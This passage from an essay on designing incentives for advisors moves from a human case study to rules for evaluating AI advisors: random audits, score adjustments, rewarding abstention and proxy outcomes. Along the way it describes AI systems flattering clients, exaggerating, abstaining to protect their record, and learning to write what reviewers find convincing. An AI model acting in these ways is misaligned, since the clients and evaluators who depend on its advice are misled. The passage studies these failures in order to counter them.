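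Paying too much would lead Clara to recommend bad projects. Even paying just enough to remove her caution is wasteful, because the last projects this adds only break even, while the company pays for every failure. In the numerical example in *Paying for Failure*, where Clara also has a personal stake, the company does best to lower her bar for recommending a project from 52.5 to 50.8 per cent, rather than to 50. The remedy also assumes that she doesn't know her own ability. If she does, she may already be taking too many risks.

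Confidential review can replace some of this pay. Suppose an internal reviewer stops one in five of the bad projects Clara recommends. If outsiders see the veto, it damages her as much as a failed launch would, and her expected loss of reputation stays at 0.020. If they see only that there was no launch, they can't tell a veto from her own advice against launching, and the loss falls to 0.004. But a reviewer who secretly stops more than a quarter of bad projects makes recommending a launch too attractive to her. With a personal stake, the limit is much lower, at about 5 per cent in the paper's example. Outsiders also learn less about who is good at the job when reviews are secret.

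### Rules for AI advisors

A client who consults several AI systems can easily ask each one separately, without mentioning their own leaning or what the other systems said. This should reduce copying, but not the errors the systems share because of similar training.

Clients should also check a random sample of answers, choosing the sample before reading any of the answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, this removes the incentive for sycophancy, though not for mild exaggeration. Checking takes staff time, since even 200 checks measure a 10 per cent error rate only to within about 4 percentage points either way.

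Some organisations will have good reason to check surprising answers more often, because more depends on them. They can do so without giving an advantage to systems that give expected answers if they adjust the score. If reviewers check half of the surprising answers and a tenth of the expected ones, each error they find among the expected ones should count five times as much. The case for random checks in AI evaluation rests on theory so far, although auditors in other fields have long used them.

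When a rater can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right, she should lean toward the one she expected less, because the well-informed chatbot's honesty in Hörner and Onuchic's model depends on her doing so. A developer could ask raters to write down the answer they expect before they see the chatbots' answers, then give the less expected one somewhat more than half the credit in a tie.

This rule is the riskiest. Raters who applied it when one answer was clearly less credible would reward exaggeration, and the proof doesn't cover cases where each chatbot has evidence the other lacks. The rule's support is also purely theoretical, so a developer should test it first on questions with known answers.

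Evaluators should give a system more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, by setting the penalty for errors to match the confidence the client needs. Testers already do this in *AA-Omniscience*, and Damani and colleagues got good results by training with a related reward for well-judged confidence. But abstaining could become a safe option like Clara's, which protects the system's record and leaves the client worse off. Evaluators should therefore report how often a system abstains as well as how often it is wrong. When the client has to decide anyway, a best guess with a probability is more useful than an abstention, and evaluators should mark it with a proper scoring rule.

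### When outcomes come too late

Scores, random checks and failure payments all need an outcome to judge the advice against. Advice on how far a government should delegate to AI, or how hard it should race a rival, may not have an outcome until long after the evaluator has rewarded the advisor. No scoring method can fix this, but there are two partial substitutes for an outcome.

One option is to score the advisor on related questions that can be answered sooner. An advisor who recommends handing benefit claims to an AI system could also forecast how many decisions an appeals panel will overturn in the next quarter, or how well staff will cope if the system is switched off for a day. The choice of questions matters because questions about cost and speed would favour enthusiasts for delegation, whose early results may look good even if the organisation is losing control.

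Questions about past events give even quicker results, because the outcomes are already known. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a set of 1,417 such questions, with a fixed collection of 15 million documents for AI systems to search. The test can detect differences in accuracy between AI advisors as small as 0.004 on the Brier score, and can separate skill at research from skill at judgement. The weakness of both kinds of question is that an advisor may forecast well over months but badly over decades, or well on elections but badly on a situation with no precedent, such as a state run largely by AI.

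The other substitute is to review the advisor's reasoning. Reviewers can catch false claims, missing evidence and arithmetic errors without waiting for an outcome. But they may find an argument more convincing because they already agree with its conclusion, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper readers did, and an AI system trained on their verdicts would learn to write what they find convincing. Prat's warning also applies, since reviewers see what the advisor chose but not what came of it. A client could reduce the problem by removing the recommendation before the review and asking only whether the evidence is accurate and complete. But then nobody would check how the advisor weighed the evidence, which is the hardest part of deciding how much to delegate.
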